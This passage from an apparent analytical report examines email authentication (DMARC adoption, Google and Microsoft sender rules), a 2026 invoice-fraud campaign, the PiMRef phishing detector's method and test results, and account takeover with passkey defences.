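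Microsoft followed on April 2, 2025, announcing rules for its consumer email services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail, in *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025). The rules took effect on May 5 for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* says that SPF and DKIM must both pass, at least one must align, and the domain must have a DMARC record, for which a policy of none is again acceptable. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* says that messages that fail these checks go to the junk folder at first and may be rejected if the sender does not fix the problem.

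According to a reply under Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem*, the company did not require a DMARC policy of quarantine or reject because it wanted to move toward stricter authentication without major disruption. Microsoft had left out business customers because their "complex mail flows" can break DMARC. A reader objected that senders have complex mail flows too.

These rules are stricter than the minimum policy suggests, because Google and Microsoft can act against unaligned bulk mail even if the domain's own policy is "none". They offer the clerk little protection, however, because a fraudster who wants one company to pay one invoice sends far fewer than 5,000 messages, and the clerk probably uses a business account, which both companies exempt. Since 2022, Google has also required every sender to Gmail to use some form of authentication, but a fraudster can meet that requirement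 with their own domain.

### How many popular domains enforce

Länge and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology scanned the same 100,000 domains every day from April to December 2025. The domains came from Tranco, a research ranking of the most popular websites. Because the list was fixed, changes in the results reflect changes the domain owners made.

The share of domains with a DMARC record rose from 55.6% to 58.4%. The researchers recommend a policy that rejects every failing message from the domain and all its subdomains, with an address for reports. The share of domains with this setup rose from 13.1% to 14.8%. At that pace, it would take about 14 years to reach half of the domains.

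At the start, 51.2% of the valid records were in the category that the researchers describe as giving recipients no protection. Most records in this category have a policy of "none", but it also includes any that enforce for the main domain and not for its subdomains. Those records do protect against forged addresses at the main domain, so 51.2% somewhat overstates the share that offer no protection.

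About 89% of the domains kept the same configuration for all eight months. Of the 19,625 domains that began with the recommended setup of reports but no enforcement, about 11% had moved to quarantine or reject, still with reports, by the end. Of the 4,069 that adopted DMARC during the study, 31% began with neither enforcement nor reports, so their owners could not use it to learn which of their messages were failing.

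Some domain owners seem to have tried enforcement and given up. The researchers found 185 domains that went from no record to quarantine and back to no record, and they suspect that too many legitimate messages failed authentication. About 1% of records were invalid, often because of a faulty reporting address, and some contained misspelled policies such as "quarantinei".

Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (2026) reports a scan of the Tranco top million domains from July 18, 2026. Of the 458,467 domains that published a DMARC record, 46.9% enforced it. Berezin runs the project at a company, Live Direct Marketing, using measurements from OpenINTEL, a Dutch research platform.

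The most common record contained only the version label and a policy of none. Including a variant without the final semicolon, it appeared on 90,746 domains, a fifth of those with a record. Berezin sees these as starter policies that owners copied to satisfy a requirement and never revisited. That reading is reasonable, since a record with a policy of none and no reports does almost nothing beyond meeting the bulk-sender rules, which require a record to exist.

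Berezin also found that the enforcing share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in 30 days and says enforcement has plateaued. One month is too short to show a trend. The share can fall without any owner weakening a policy, if new adopters start at "none" or if the ranking changes. In the Karlsruhe study's fixed list, the recommended setup grew from about 24% to 25% of all records in eight months. Länge and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found almost 75% of records at "none" in 2021. The samples differ, but together they suggest slow growth over several years.

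### Why the counts differ

Companies that sell DMARC services publish their own counts, which vary widely. DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) covers about 5.5 million domains, and the company's *DMARC enforcement gap* compares that scan with counts by two other vendors, Red Sift and EasyDMARC. All three vendors have a commercial interest in showing that many domains still need help.

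| Count | Domains | Have a DMARC record | Enforce, as a share of all domains | Enforce, as a share of those with a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Länge and colleagues, April 2025 | 100,000 most popular | 55.6% | 26% | 47% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | 1 million most popular | 46% | 22% | 47% |
| EasyDMARC (vendor), about March 2026 | 1.8 million with the most traffic | 52% | 23% | 44% |
| DMARCguard (vendor), February 2026 | 5.5 million | 30% | 13% | 42% |
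| Red Sift (vendor), December 2025 | 73.3 million | 15% | 2.5%, reject only | 17%, reject only |

Much of the variation comes from which domains each scan covers. Popular domains are more likely to have a record, so the share with one generally falls as a scan includes more obscure domains. Among domains with a record, the enforcing share varies much less, from 42% to 47% in the four counts that treat quarantine as enforcement.

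The figures also depend on how each source defines enforcement. Red Sift counts only domains with a reject policy. Länge and colleagues count a domain as enforcing only if the policy also covers subdomains, whereas Berezin requires the policy to apply to all failing messages, so it is partly a coincidence that both their scans found about 47%. Far fewer domains combine enforcement with reporting, only around 9% according to EasyDMARC.

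The share of domains that enforce authentication can also differ from the share of mail that comes from them. If one enforcing domain sends 9,000 messages and nine non-enforcing domains send 1,000 between them, only 10% of the domains enforce authentication, but 90% of the messages come from a domain that does. About a third of the domains in Berezin's scan lack the DNS record that normally directs incoming mail to a server.

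According to TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026*, 87.5% of the messages that the internet company Cloudflare scanned in the third quarter of 2025 passed DMARC, 6.0% failed, and 6.5% came from domains without a DMARC policy. The figures cover mail that Cloudflare processes for its customers, so they may not represent email as a whole. A pass also doesn't show that a domain enforces DMARC, because messages from a domain with a policy of none can pass, as can spam from a domain the spammer owns.

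Even Cloudflare's own figures conflict. *Why 46% of All Emails Fail DMARC*, a blog post by the vendor DMARCPulse, cites a 2026 threat report in which Cloudflare found that nearly 46% of 450 million emails failed DMARC. The difference is so large that the two figures probably cover different kinds of mail, and neither is a safe estimate for email in general.

A fraudster chooses which domain to forge, so the clerk's risk depends on whether the few domains the clerk trusts have an enforcing policy. Counts of all domains or all messages don't quite measure this. Even a domain that sends no mail can be useful to a fraudster if its name is familiar. Large companies are more likely than average to have an enforcing policy. DMARCguard cites an EasyDMARC count from 2025 in which 93.8% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had a DMARC record and 62.7% enforced it. Small suppliers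 like Harlow Print are probably less well protected.

### Whether unauthenticated mail has fallen

Kumaran of Google reported that Gmail users received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages after the company began requiring some form of authentication in 2022. This drop came before the bulk-sender rules, though later accounts could easily attribute it to them.

*Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, published by Valimail, which sells DMARC services, relays figures that Google gave to Forbes about the 2024 rules. Unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, or 265 billion messages, in 2024, and 50% more bulk senders followed best security practices. tech360.tv reports the same figures.

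The 265 billion equals only about 18 days of blocking, since Kumaran says Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails every day. More importantly, the figures do not show how much of the fall in unauthenticated messages came from Gmail turning away forgeries and how much from honest companies starting to authenticate newsletters they were already sending. The rise in compliant bulk senders suggests that the second reason accounts for a good part of the fall.

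The second reason is still useful, because wider adoption makes a missing credential stronger evidence of fraud. But this helps only against fraudsters who do not authenticate their own mail.

Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* gives a figure closer to actual fraud, with users reporting 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Google credits new Gmail security features in general, so the figure cannot show how much authentication contributed.

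### Low adoption and the limits of the method

Low enforcement shows that many domain owners have not asked receivers to act on DMARC failures, but it is not evidence that DMARC works badly for those who have. A message that forges a domain's exact address does not reach the inbox, however well a model wrote it, if the domain has a policy of reject, its legitimate mail carries aligned signatures, and the receiver honors the policy. Google says it generally applies the sending domain's policy to messages that fail.

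DMARC also partly avoids the problem that early adopters of a credential get little protection until others join. By publishing a policy of reject, Harlow Print tells receivers that nearly all honest mail from its domain should pass. If 99.5% of that mail passes and no forgery does, a failure multiplies the odds of forgery by 200, even if no other company uses DMARC. The bulk-sender rules accept a policy of none, which cannot provide this benefit, so the many domains still at none are weak evidence that stronger requirements would fail.

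Some of the owners' reluctance, however, comes from the method itself, because enforcement can block legitimate mail that has passed through a mailing list or an overlooked server, and finding those servers takes work. One reader of Berezin's article, who runs mail servers for family members, had considered quarantine but feared it would worsen existing delivery problems and had no time to process the reports. The owner does the work and risks losing mail, while much of the benefit goes to recipients such as the clerk. Better instructions could correct misspelled policies and missing report addresses, but the bookkeeper's post would still fail authentication.

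Universal enforcement would also fail to stop fraud that does not need a forged domain. Herr and Levine say DMARC addresses only "specific forms of exact-domain spoofing". As more domains enforce DMARC, the share of fraud that uses such spoofing can shrink, because fraudsters can switch to addresses that pass. Neither the scans of DNS records nor Google's figures measure how often fraudsters switch.

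## The August 2026 invoice fraud and checks on claimed identity

Enforcing DMARC keeps a fraudster from sending mail under a company's exact domain, but the fraudster can still use the name of the person who runs the company. In more than a million emails that Microsoft detected between August 3 and 5, 2026, fraudsters posed as chief executives and other senior staff and asked accounts departments at the executives' companies to pay an invoice of nearly $50,000. The sender addresses Microsoft published belong to apparently unrelated domains.

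PiMRef, one of the ten detectors that Chen and colleagues tested, is designed to catch this kind of fraud. It identifies the organization that supposedly sent an email, then checks whether that organization uses the sending domain.

### An invoice and an invented conversation

On July 31, the fraudsters registered service-nowinc, a domain resembling the name of the business software company ServiceNow, and a second domain to receive replies. They then sent the emails through accounts at several third-party email services. Microsoft lists nine sender addresses, each at a different domain, and says that 87.7% of the emails went to users in the United States.

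Each email opened with a short note approving the "invoice below", signed with the name and email address of the recipient's chief executive. A detailed invoice followed, billing the recipient's company for a year's subscription to ServiceNow. The email ended with earlier messages in which the executive and ServiceNow's president appeared to discuss the purchase. The fraudsters had invented the whole conversation. They requested payment through ACH, the US system for bank transfers, and the receiving bank varied between samples.

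IRONSCALES, an email security company, analyzed a message that used the same two domains and billed a home-services group for $49,465.90. In the quoted thread, the executive said there was no need to copy him. IRONSCALES argues that this line encouraged the reader to skip the one control that reliably works against such fraud, confirming the payment with the person who supposedly authorized it.

KnowBe4's *Microsoft Observed 7.6 Billion Phishing Emails in Q2 2026* (2026) reports that Microsoft detected 2.4 billion phishing emails in June 2026, or about 240 million every three days. At that rate, the campaign's million emails would account for roughly 0.4% of three days' phishing. The campaign was still large for a single operation. Microsoft (2026) linked only 1.2 million messages in all of June to Tycoon2FA, a phishing service whose infrastructure it had disrupted in March. Microsoft does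 not say how many of the August emails reached an inbox or whether any company paid.

The technique was at least a year old. Mendahun (2025), in *BEC Campaign Using AI Generated Fake Email Threads*, described similar fraud for Mimecast, another email security company. Those emails also contained invented threads in which a chief executive approved an invoice. When the scammers posed as well-known brands such as LinkedIn and ZoomInfo, they asked for about $12,000 to $90,000.

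### How much AI wrote

Microsoft found most of its evidence of AI in the emails' HTML code, which recipients do not see. Long comments explained what each section was for, and the templates were highly uniform. Microsoft also mentions em dashes and banners made of equals signs. It cautions that these features suggest generative AI but do not by themselves establish how much of the content AI produced. Smalley (2026) relays this caution in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* but still presents the campaign as an example of fraudsters' growing use of AI.

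The caution is justified because human programmers also comment their code, and many people use em dashes. Even if a model wrote the template, ordinary mail-merge software could have filled in the rest. Microsoft found that the invoice numbers and the story stayed largely the same across samples while the company details changed, so a million emails may have required only a few requests to a model.

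Mendahun relied partly on weaker evidence, treating fluent, coherent text without grammatical errors as a strong sign that a language model wrote it. The 2025 emails also had telling comments in their code, which labeled the parts of the invented thread with phrases such as "CEO confirmation". A filter could look for them, but a fraudster can delete such comments from a template in seconds without changing what the recipient sees.

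### What DMARC could test

DMARC tests only the domain in the From address, and the August emails made nearly all their claims about identity elsewhere.

| Part of the email | What it suggested | Does DMARC test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Domain in the From address | An unrelated organization sent the email | Yes |
| Display name beside that address | The chief executive sent it | No |
| Reply-To name and address | Replies would go to the chief executive | No |
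| Signature | The chief executive wrote it | No |
| Quoted thread | ServiceNow's president had discussed the purchase | No |
| Invoice | ServiceNow was owed the money | No |

Even if ServiceNow and the recipient's company both had a policy of reject, those policies would not have stopped an email sent from one of the listed addresses, because neither company's domain was in the From line. The lookalike domain did not need to pass a check because it appeared only as text, in the address of ServiceNow's supposed president and in the contact details on the invoice.

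Microsoft does not report whether the emails passed SPF, DKIM or DMARC. The one message IRONSCALES reports on passed all three. The checks verified the domain of an unrelated European insurance provider, and Microsoft's filter delivered the message to a senior accountant's inbox, where the only visible warning was a standard safety tip about a first contact from a new sender. IRONSCALES did not establish how the fraudsters gained access to the insurer's sending service and says nothing proves they took over an account. One message is also not enough to determine how many of the million others passed.

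Other fraudsters send mail from a domain they own. Kroll's *The Industrialized Fraud Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes how the town of Surfside Beach, South Carolina, lost $545,000 after it received a single email from a lookalike domain with instructions to pay for an infrastructure project by ACH instead of by check.

*PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how common this is. In PhishPot, an open repository of phishing emails, they found that only 10% of the emails forged the sender's address. The other 90% came from accounts or domains the attackers controlled, and impersonated someone through the display name or the text.

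DMARC may be relevant to more than a tenth of attempts. If mail servers reject forged messages before anyone can collect them, a repository will understate how often attackers try forgery. Some attackers behind the 90% may also have given up on forgery because authentication made it harder. The split is a better guide to the phishing that people still receive, although it comes from one repository, whose emails date from September 2023 to November 2024.

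### Reading the email to find out whom to verify

Liu and colleagues presented the current version of their work at the CCS security conference in November 2026. They start from the idea that a convincing phishing email often makes a claim that outside facts contradict. The sender's identity is the easiest such claim to check, and PiMRef checks it in four steps.

1. It turns the email and common types of attachment into page images and uses text recognition to read them. This defeats tricks such as hiding invisible characters between the letters of a word.
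2. A small language model marks the phrases that state who the sender is and those that ask the reader to do something, such as click a link, reply or download a file.
3. PiMRef looks up each claimed identity in a reference list and retrieves the organization's official email domains. The matching tolerates some misspellings, so "payppall" can still lead to PayPal.
4. It compares these domains with the domain of the sender's address.

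Let d be the sender's domain and D the set of official domains for all the identities that the email claims. PiMRef raises an alarm if

D is not empty, d is not in D, and the email asks for action.

Suppose the clerk receives an email presented as a ServiceNow invoice but sent from an insurer's domain. It asks the clerk to reply for a PDF copy. D contains ServiceNow's domains and d is the insurer's, so PiMRef raises an alarm and shows the clerk which identity and domain conflict.

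Emails that impersonate someone inside the recipient's organization often name no organization. PiMRef assigns phrases such as "Dear colleague" to an identity called Internal, whose official domain is the recipient's own. Without this identity, recall on a standard collection of phishing emails fell from 91% to 65%.

PiMRef therefore depends on content inspection, although it does not judge whether the wording sounds fraudulent. It has to extract the claimed identity from the message, whereas DMARC takes the domain it verifies from a fixed header field. An extraction error can make PiMRef verify the wrong identity. PiMRef also requires that the email request an action, which it checks using only the text. When Liu and colleagues removed this requirement, the false-positive rate rose from 1.2% to 13.8%, while recall improved by only one percentage point.

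PiMRef's evaluation did not include the August campaign. The system would have a reasonable chance of catching an email like the one IRONSCALES analyzed, because neither ServiceNow nor the recipient's company owned the sending domain. The fraudsters had drawn ServiceNow's name as vector graphics, which IRONSCALES says most inspection tools do not read, but PiMRef would render the page and use text recognition to read the name.

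The result would still depend on which names PiMRef identified as the sender's. If a real chief executive forwarded a real ServiceNow invoice and PiMRef identified only ServiceNow, it would raise a false alarm, because the email came from the domain of the executive's company. If it identified both ServiceNow and Internal, the company's domain would be in D and the email would pass. But fraudsters may be able to exploit the rule, because it accepts a match with any claimed identity. Someone sending through an insurer's domain might avoid an alarm by also presenting the email as a notice from the insurer, if the insurer is on the reference list.

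### Test results

The paper's abstract gives PiMRef a false-positive rate of 0.81% and a recall of 90.7–93.1% on two collections of conventional phishing. The detailed results differ slightly, with recall of 91.2% and 93.1% and 25 false alarms among 2,103 legitimate emails (1.19%). In those results, 0.81% is the false-positive rate of SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter, so the abstract's false-positive rate for PiMRef is probably a mistake.

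To test PiMRef on machine-written phishing, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write invitations to 681 researchers with public profiles. The prompts gave each researcher's likely interests and named a real organization to impersonate. None asked for anything that looked malicious, so the team did not have to evade the model's safeguards. PiMRef caught 86.4% of the resulting 14,672 emails.

| Detector | Legitimate emails flagged | Conventional phishing caught (2,053 emails) | LLM-written phishing caught (14,672 emails) |
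|---|---|---|---|
| PiMRef | 1.2% | 91.2% | 86.4% |
| HelpHed, stacking version | 14.6% | 91.5% | 96.3% |
| ChatSpamDetector | 9.9% | 36.6% | 76.0% |
| RSpamd | 3.9% | 50.6% | 0.3% |
| SpamAssassin | 0.8% | 2.5% | 0.15% |

HelpHed, a classifier that combines features of an email's text and structure, caught more of the machine-written phishing but flagged about twelve times as many legitimate emails. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RSpamd and SpamAssassin. Both are ordinary spam filters that rely partly on blacklists of links and sending servers, and the machine-written emails had fake links and never traveled over the internet.

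A further test supports the idea that identity checks can still work when the wording changes. Liu and colleagues took 500 of the machine-written emails and had GPT-4o rearrange their parts while keeping the claimed sender. PiMRef caught 81.0% of the new versions, compared with 47.6% for ChatSpamDetector and 1.6% for HelpHed. PiMRef also flagged none of the 500 legitimate emails that GPT-4o had rewritten in the style of the phishing invitations.

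These recall figures apply to phishing that impersonates a real organization. The researchers discarded 5,758 generated emails, 28% of the original total, because the organizations in them did not exist. From another collection, E-PhishGen, they used only the 2,529 of 8,308 emails that imitated real organizations. PiMRef caught 84% of those. If it missed all the others, its recall on the whole collection would be about 25%.

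In the field study, PiMRef ran on the computers of only three volunteers at one institution. It checked 9,369 emails, including 87 simulated phishing emails that the researchers sent with the volunteers' consent. PiMRef caught all 87, while the university's filter caught three. The volunteers also confirmed six real phishing emails, but they gave feedback only on messages that PiMRef or another tested detector had flagged, so the study could not count phishing emails that every detector missed.

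Liu and colleagues report a precision of 90.29% for PiMRef, which matches 93 correct alarms and 10 false ones. But the researchers had planted the emails behind 87 of the correct alarms. Without those, PiMRef would have raised about 16 alarms, and only six would have been right. Its false alarm rate was still low, with 10 among more than 9,000 legitimate emails.

PiMRef's recall was somewhat lower on two collections of real phishing. It caught 80.5% of 1,868 emails from a university's spam feed and 87.1% of 70 emails sent to an address that the researchers had submitted to phishing sites. The spam feed contains only emails that the university's filter had already caught, so it cannot show how well PiMRef would catch what the filter misses, where a second detector would be most useful.

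### What 10,000 emails would look like

If 10 of 10,000 emails are phishing and PiMRef catches 90% of them, it would stop nine. The number of legitimate emails it would flag depends on which measured false-positive rate is closest to the rate in real use.

| Measurement | False-positive rate | Good emails flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.81% | 81 | 10% |
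| Detailed results for 2,103 emails | 1.19% | 119 | 7% |
| Larger collection of 90,155 emails | 0.28% | 28 | 24% |
| Field study | about 0.11% | 11 | 45% |

At the rate given in the abstract, nine out of ten alarms would be false. Even in the most favorable case, slightly more than half would be. An organization could therefore use PiMRef to warn people or to select emails for a closer look, but using it to block emails automatically would also stop a lot of legitimate mail.

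Most of the false alarms in the larger collection came from organizations that sent mail through another company's domain. For example, Netflix sent notices to investors through a third-party service, and *The Wall Street Journal* wrote to subscribers from the domain of its parent company, Dow Jones. PiMRef correctly detected that the name and domain did not match, but the mismatch was innocent. Much of this mail dates from before 2010, so it may not reflect how often companies now use outside services.

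Ten senders caused 216 of the 250 false alarms. Liu and colleagues suggest exempting specific pairs of address and identity, so that someone using the Dow Jones address could write as *The Wall Street Journal* but would still cause an alarm by claiming to be a bank. They have not worked out who would approve these exemptions or how to withdraw one after an attacker gains control of the address.

A good explanation might make false alarms easier to tolerate. In one experiment, 20 volunteers with a background in computer science judged five phishing and five legitimate emails. Those who saw PiMRef's explanations judged 92% of the emails correctly and took about 37 seconds on each, compared with 69% and 50 seconds for those who saw only the emails. But in a real inbox, where phishing is rare and many alarms are false, people might learn to ignore the explanations.

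### Names that are not on the list

PiMRef can check an identity only if its reference list includes the right domains. Liu and colleagues built their first list by having an AI agent search for the official domains of 5,600 organizations that phishers often impersonate. The agent found domains for 3,650 of them. In a sample of 100 identities that the researchers checked by hand, 97% of the domains the agent found were correct, and it found 93% of the correct domains.

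PiMRef can look up a new organization when an email first mentions it. The search takes about seven minutes and runs separately from the check on the email, so the first message may arrive before PiMRef has anything to compare it with. A fraudster with a convincing website might also get a lookalike domain onto the list. The search agent collects addresses from websites that seem official and confirms that their domains can receive mail, but a lookalike domain can receive mail too. The paper does not test this risk.

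A general list of popular phishing targets is unlikely to include a small supplier such as Harlow Print. The clerk's employer could add it, since Liu and colleagues allow organizations to supply their own lists, and an accounts department normally has contact details for the suppliers it pays. Such a list might have helped Surfside Beach if it had included the contractor's real domain.

Individuals are harder to verify than companies. An email that shows only the finance director's name may contain no phrase that PiMRef recognizes as a claim to be a colleague. To detect a mismatch between the name and the sender's address, PiMRef would need a record of who the director is and which addresses the director uses. Liu and colleagues leave claims to be an executive for future work because verifying them requires information about the organization. This is a serious gap for business email compromise,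 since the August emails relied on such a claim. PiMRef's best chance of catching them would be through ServiceNow's name.

Fraudsters can also be vague. PiMRef might not recognize Kaiser Permanente, a US health care company, if an email called it only "KP". Liu and colleagues argue that vagueness makes an email less believable. That is plausible for a message from a stranger, but less so for a short note that appears to come from the boss, because people often write to colleagues without saying where they work. PiMRef also missed an email with a malicious attachment from a sender posing as a coworker, because the text never asked the recipient to open the attachment.

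### Authentic senders who are not trustworthy

PiMRef does not replace DMARC. If a fraudster forges ServiceNow's exact domain, the name and the domain match, so PiMRef raises no alarm. Liu and colleagues assume that DMARC will stop such an email first, but if the forged domain has no enforcing policy, the email could get past both checks.

| Type of fraud | DMARC | PiMRef |
|---|---|---|
| Forges the exact domain of a company that enforces DMARC | Fails, so receivers can block it | No alarm |
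| Forges the exact domain of a company with a policy of none | Fails, but may still arrive | No alarm |
| Comes from a lookalike domain that the fraudster owns | Can pass | Alarm if the real company is on the list |
| Uses a known company's name but comes from an unrelated domain | Can pass | Alarm if the company is on the list |
| Comes from a hijacked account at the real company | Passes | No alarm |

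PiMRef also raises the alarms in the table only if it recognizes both the claimed name and a request for action. Neither method detects a message sent from a hijacked account, because the name, domain and authentication are all genuine.

An attacker can sometimes get an authentic address without hijacking anything. IRONSCALES describes a phishing email, designed to steal login details, that came from a real customer account on ServiceNow's platform. The attacker needed only a subscription, not a lookalike domain or a stolen password. An identity check that lists the platform's domain as official would pass the email, because ServiceNow's servers did send it.

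Herr and Levine write that a DMARC pass carries no "value assertion" about the message or the domain's owner, so it does not guarantee that the message is safe to deliver. A pass does give the receiver a reliable name to which it can attach a reputation. A domain that has sent honest invoices for ten years has earned some trust, and a fraudster cannot easily exploit that trust without access to the domain's mail.

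A new domain has no such record. IRONSCALES's *Full Authentication Pass, Zero Legitimacy* describes a March 2026 case in which fraudsters registered a domain for a supposed yacht dealer in Miami and used it 25 days later to send a false payment confirmation. The email passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. If the dealer was invented, there was no real company domain to check the claim against. Microsoft's filter still classified the email as phishing with high confidence, so it must have used evidence other than the authentication results.

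A filter can also use the age of a domain as evidence. In the ServiceNow fraud, the invoice's issue date was 29 days before the lookalike domain printed on it was registered. IRONSCALES recommends checking the age of every domain mentioned in an invoice, as well as the sender's domain. That check also requires software to read the invoice, and a domain that is only a few days old is much more suspicious beside the name of an established company than beside that of a new business.

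## Messages sent from compromised accounts

In an account takeover, an attacker gains control of a genuine account. Messages sent from that account pass sender authentication without forgery, and the account may also have a history of years of honest mail, which a newly registered domain lacks.

Suppose a fraudster gets into the billing mailbox at Harlow Print, the clerk's supplier. The fraudster finds a recent conversation about an order and replies: "We have changed banks. Please pay this invoice to the account below." Harlow Print's server adds a DKIM signature, as it does for any logged-in user, so the fraudster doesn't need the signing key.

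| What the clerk or a filter could check | Result |
|---|---|
| SPF, DKIM and DMARC | Pass |
| Whether the company's name matches the domain | It matches |
| History of the domain | Years of honest invoices |
| Earlier messages in the thread | Genuine |
| Bank account | New |

The authentication results are correct, because the email did come from Harlow Print's domain, but they don't establish that Harlow Print's staff wrote it. The fraudster can also read past emails in the mailbox to learn how the staff write, what the clerk has ordered and when payment is due. The senders of the August invoices had to invent such correspondence.

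### How attackers took accounts in 2026

Between April 14 and 16, 2026, Microsoft observed a phishing campaign that targeted more than 35,000 users at over 13,000 organizations. The emails posed as notices from the recipient's employer about a "code of conduct review". A link in the attached PDF eventually led to a Microsoft sign-in page that the attackers relayed through their own server. Victims who signed in got into their accounts as usual, but the attackers captured the session token, which keeps a user signed in. A one-time code from a phone does not prevent this, because the relay passes the code on to Microsoft.

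The 35,000 figure counts people targeted, and Microsoft does not say how many of them signed in. The emails came from domains that the attackers probably owned, not from hijacked accounts, and they passed authentication. An identity check like PiMRef's might have caught some of them, since they were made to look internal but came from outside. Checking senders can therefore prevent some takeovers, but it cannot detect them afterward.

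Since May 2026, Microsoft has tracked other account takeovers that often start with a call or text to an employee's personal phone rather than an email. Someone posing as the company's IT helpdesk says the employee must urgently update a passkey, a cryptographic key that replaces a password. Some victims then sign in through a relayed page. Others enter a code on Microsoft's real site, which authorizes the attackers' software to use the account. The attackers typically add their own sign-in method so they can return.

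Microsoft reports that in "a smaller number of cases" the attackers used a compromised account to send similar messages to the owner's colleagues in Microsoft Teams, where DMARC does not apply. It gives no count. The attackers mostly collected documents and email, and Microsoft links some of the groups to extortion. The same access would also let a fraudster send false invoices.

### How much fraud comes from hijacked accounts

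BEC losses reported to the FBI rose 10% in 2025, from $2.77 billion to $3.05 billion. The FBI does not break these losses down by whether the attacker used a forged address, a lookalike domain or a hijacked account, and no other public source appears to do so.

The FBI lists about 4,700 complaints of "account takeover", with losses of $360 million. These figures appear beside a warning about criminals posing as bank support staff, so they should not be read as the share of BEC that came from hijacked mailboxes.

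Nacha's *Business Email Compromise Attempts Rose Sharply in 2025, Report Finds* (2026) describes a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals in which 74% of organizations encountered BEC in 2025. It reports that 85% received spoofed emails and more than half received emails from lookalike domains. These are percentages of organizations, some of which received both, so they do not show what share of attacks used each method either.

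Abnormal AI's *2026 Attack Landscape Report* (2026) found that 13% of business email compromise attacks came from hijacked accounts inside the recipient's own organization, and that this share rose steeply with the organization's size. The company, which sells email security, analyzed about 797,000 messages sampled from 159 million attacks in the second half of 2025.

| Mailboxes at the organization | Share of BEC from hijacked internal accounts |
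|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 0.24% |
| 1,001–5,000 | 1.1% |
| 5,001–10,000 | 7.1% |
| 10,001–50,000 | 17.8% |
| More than 50,000 | 23.2% |

Abnormal AI also examined more than 18,500 campaigns that impersonated suppliers or other business partners. Only 8.95% used a supplier's real account, but the share varied widely with what the attacker asked for. The last column of this table can be calculated from the other two.

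| Request | Share of campaigns | Used the supplier's real account | Share of all campaigns from real accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay or discuss an invoice | 41.3% | 0.95% | 4% |
| Change bank details | 23.6% | 26.5% | 70% |
| Discuss a payment | 19.8% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Provide a quote | 15.3% | 12.8% | 22% |

According to Abnormal AI, attackers take the trouble to obtain a more credible sender because a new bank account invites scrutiny. An ordinary invoice often succeeds without one.

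These figures suggest that roughly 15–18% of BEC comes from compromised accounts. The 18,500 campaigns belong to a category that makes up 26% of BEC, so at least 0.26 × 8.95%, or about 2%, of BEC comes from hijacked supplier accounts. If the rate is the same for all supplier impersonation, which makes up 61% of BEC, that share rises to about 5%. Internal accounts add another 13%.

The estimate rests on data from one vendor, Abnormal AI, which sells software that looks for unusual behavior and so benefits if customers worry about attacks that pass authentication. The estimate could be too high for that reason, but it could also be too low, because messages from hijacked accounts are harder to detect and Abnormal AI can count only what it detects. LevelBlue, another security company, found that most BEC attackers use free webmail services, which also suggests that hijacked business accounts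 are a minority.

The share of losses could be much larger than the share of attempts. Let s be the share of BEC attempts that come from hijacked accounts, and let k be the average loss per such attempt divided by the average loss per other attempt. Hijacked accounts then cause

sk / (sk + 1 − s)

of all losses. If s is 16%, they cause 16% of losses when k is 1, 36% when k is 3 and 66% when k is 10. Applied to the FBI's total, that range runs from about $0.5 billion to $2 billion. Nobody has published a measurement of k, but it is probably above 1, since attackers would otherwise have little reason to take over an account first.

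### Lateral phishing in 2018 and since

Lateral phishing is the use of a hijacked company account to phish new victims, often the account owner's colleagues. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon et al., 2019), the first large study of it, analyzed 113 million emails sent by employees at 92 organizations, all Barracuda customers, between April and October 2018. It found 1,902 phishing emails from 154 hijacked accounts.

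Ho and colleagues chose 23 of the organizations because these had already reported lateral phishing. Of the 69 chosen at random, 10 (14%) had at least one attack in the seven months. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be from about 8% to 25%.

To decide whether a phishing email came from a hijacked account or an outsider, the researchers counted a pass on SPF or DKIM as evidence of hijacking. Authentication was still useful because it showed which organization had a compromised account.

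Most attackers made little use of what they could read in the mailbox. Only 7% of the 180 incidents had content tailored to the recipient or organization, and only three addressed recipients by name. Nearly all the attackers wrote to more than 100 people, and personalizing that many emails would have required automation. At least 11% of the hijacked accounts led to the takeover of another account. The true share is probably higher, because the method could detect a new takeover only if the attacker used the newly hijacked account to send more phishing.

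Language models have since made personalization much easier, as the German university experiment showed. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) considers an attacker who has both a compromised account and a language model. The account's mailbox could supply the kind of internal information that made LLM-written emails far more successful in the study by Bethany and colleagues.

No later study in this literature repeats the 2018 measurement across a random sample of organizations. Abnormal AI found that hijacked internal accounts sent 2.3% of the phishing it observed in late 2025, and 7.1% in education. We cannot tell from these figures whether lateral phishing has become more common, because they are shares of attacks and the 14% from 2018 is a share of organizations.

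### Making accounts harder to steal

Microsoft recommends phishing-resistant sign-in, which includes passkeys and physical security keys. The user's device holds a private key that works only for the website where the user registered it. If an attacker relays Microsoft's sign-in page from another domain, the domain doesn't match and the key does not produce a valid response. An attacker also can't trick the user into typing the key into a fake page, as they could with a password or a one-time code.

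This is also a provenance check, but it verifies the website to the user's device rather than the sender to the recipient. It is easier to automate than the clerk's decision because the device only has to compare the site's domain with the registered one, not judge whether a code of conduct review sounds plausible.

Passkeys would have blocked the relay used in the April campaign if the affected accounts had not also accepted weaker sign-in methods. They offer less protection when a victim enters the attackers' code on Microsoft's real site, because the domain is correct and the victim's approval gives the attackers access. Microsoft therefore advises companies to block that kind of sign-in unless they need it.

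Attackers can also target the process for adding or replacing a sign-in method. Microsoft recommends requiring phishing-resistant sign-in and a company-managed device before anyone can add a sign-in method, and checking identity carefully before a helpdesk resets an account. After a takeover, the company has to change the password, end existing sessions, and remove any sign-in methods the attacker added.

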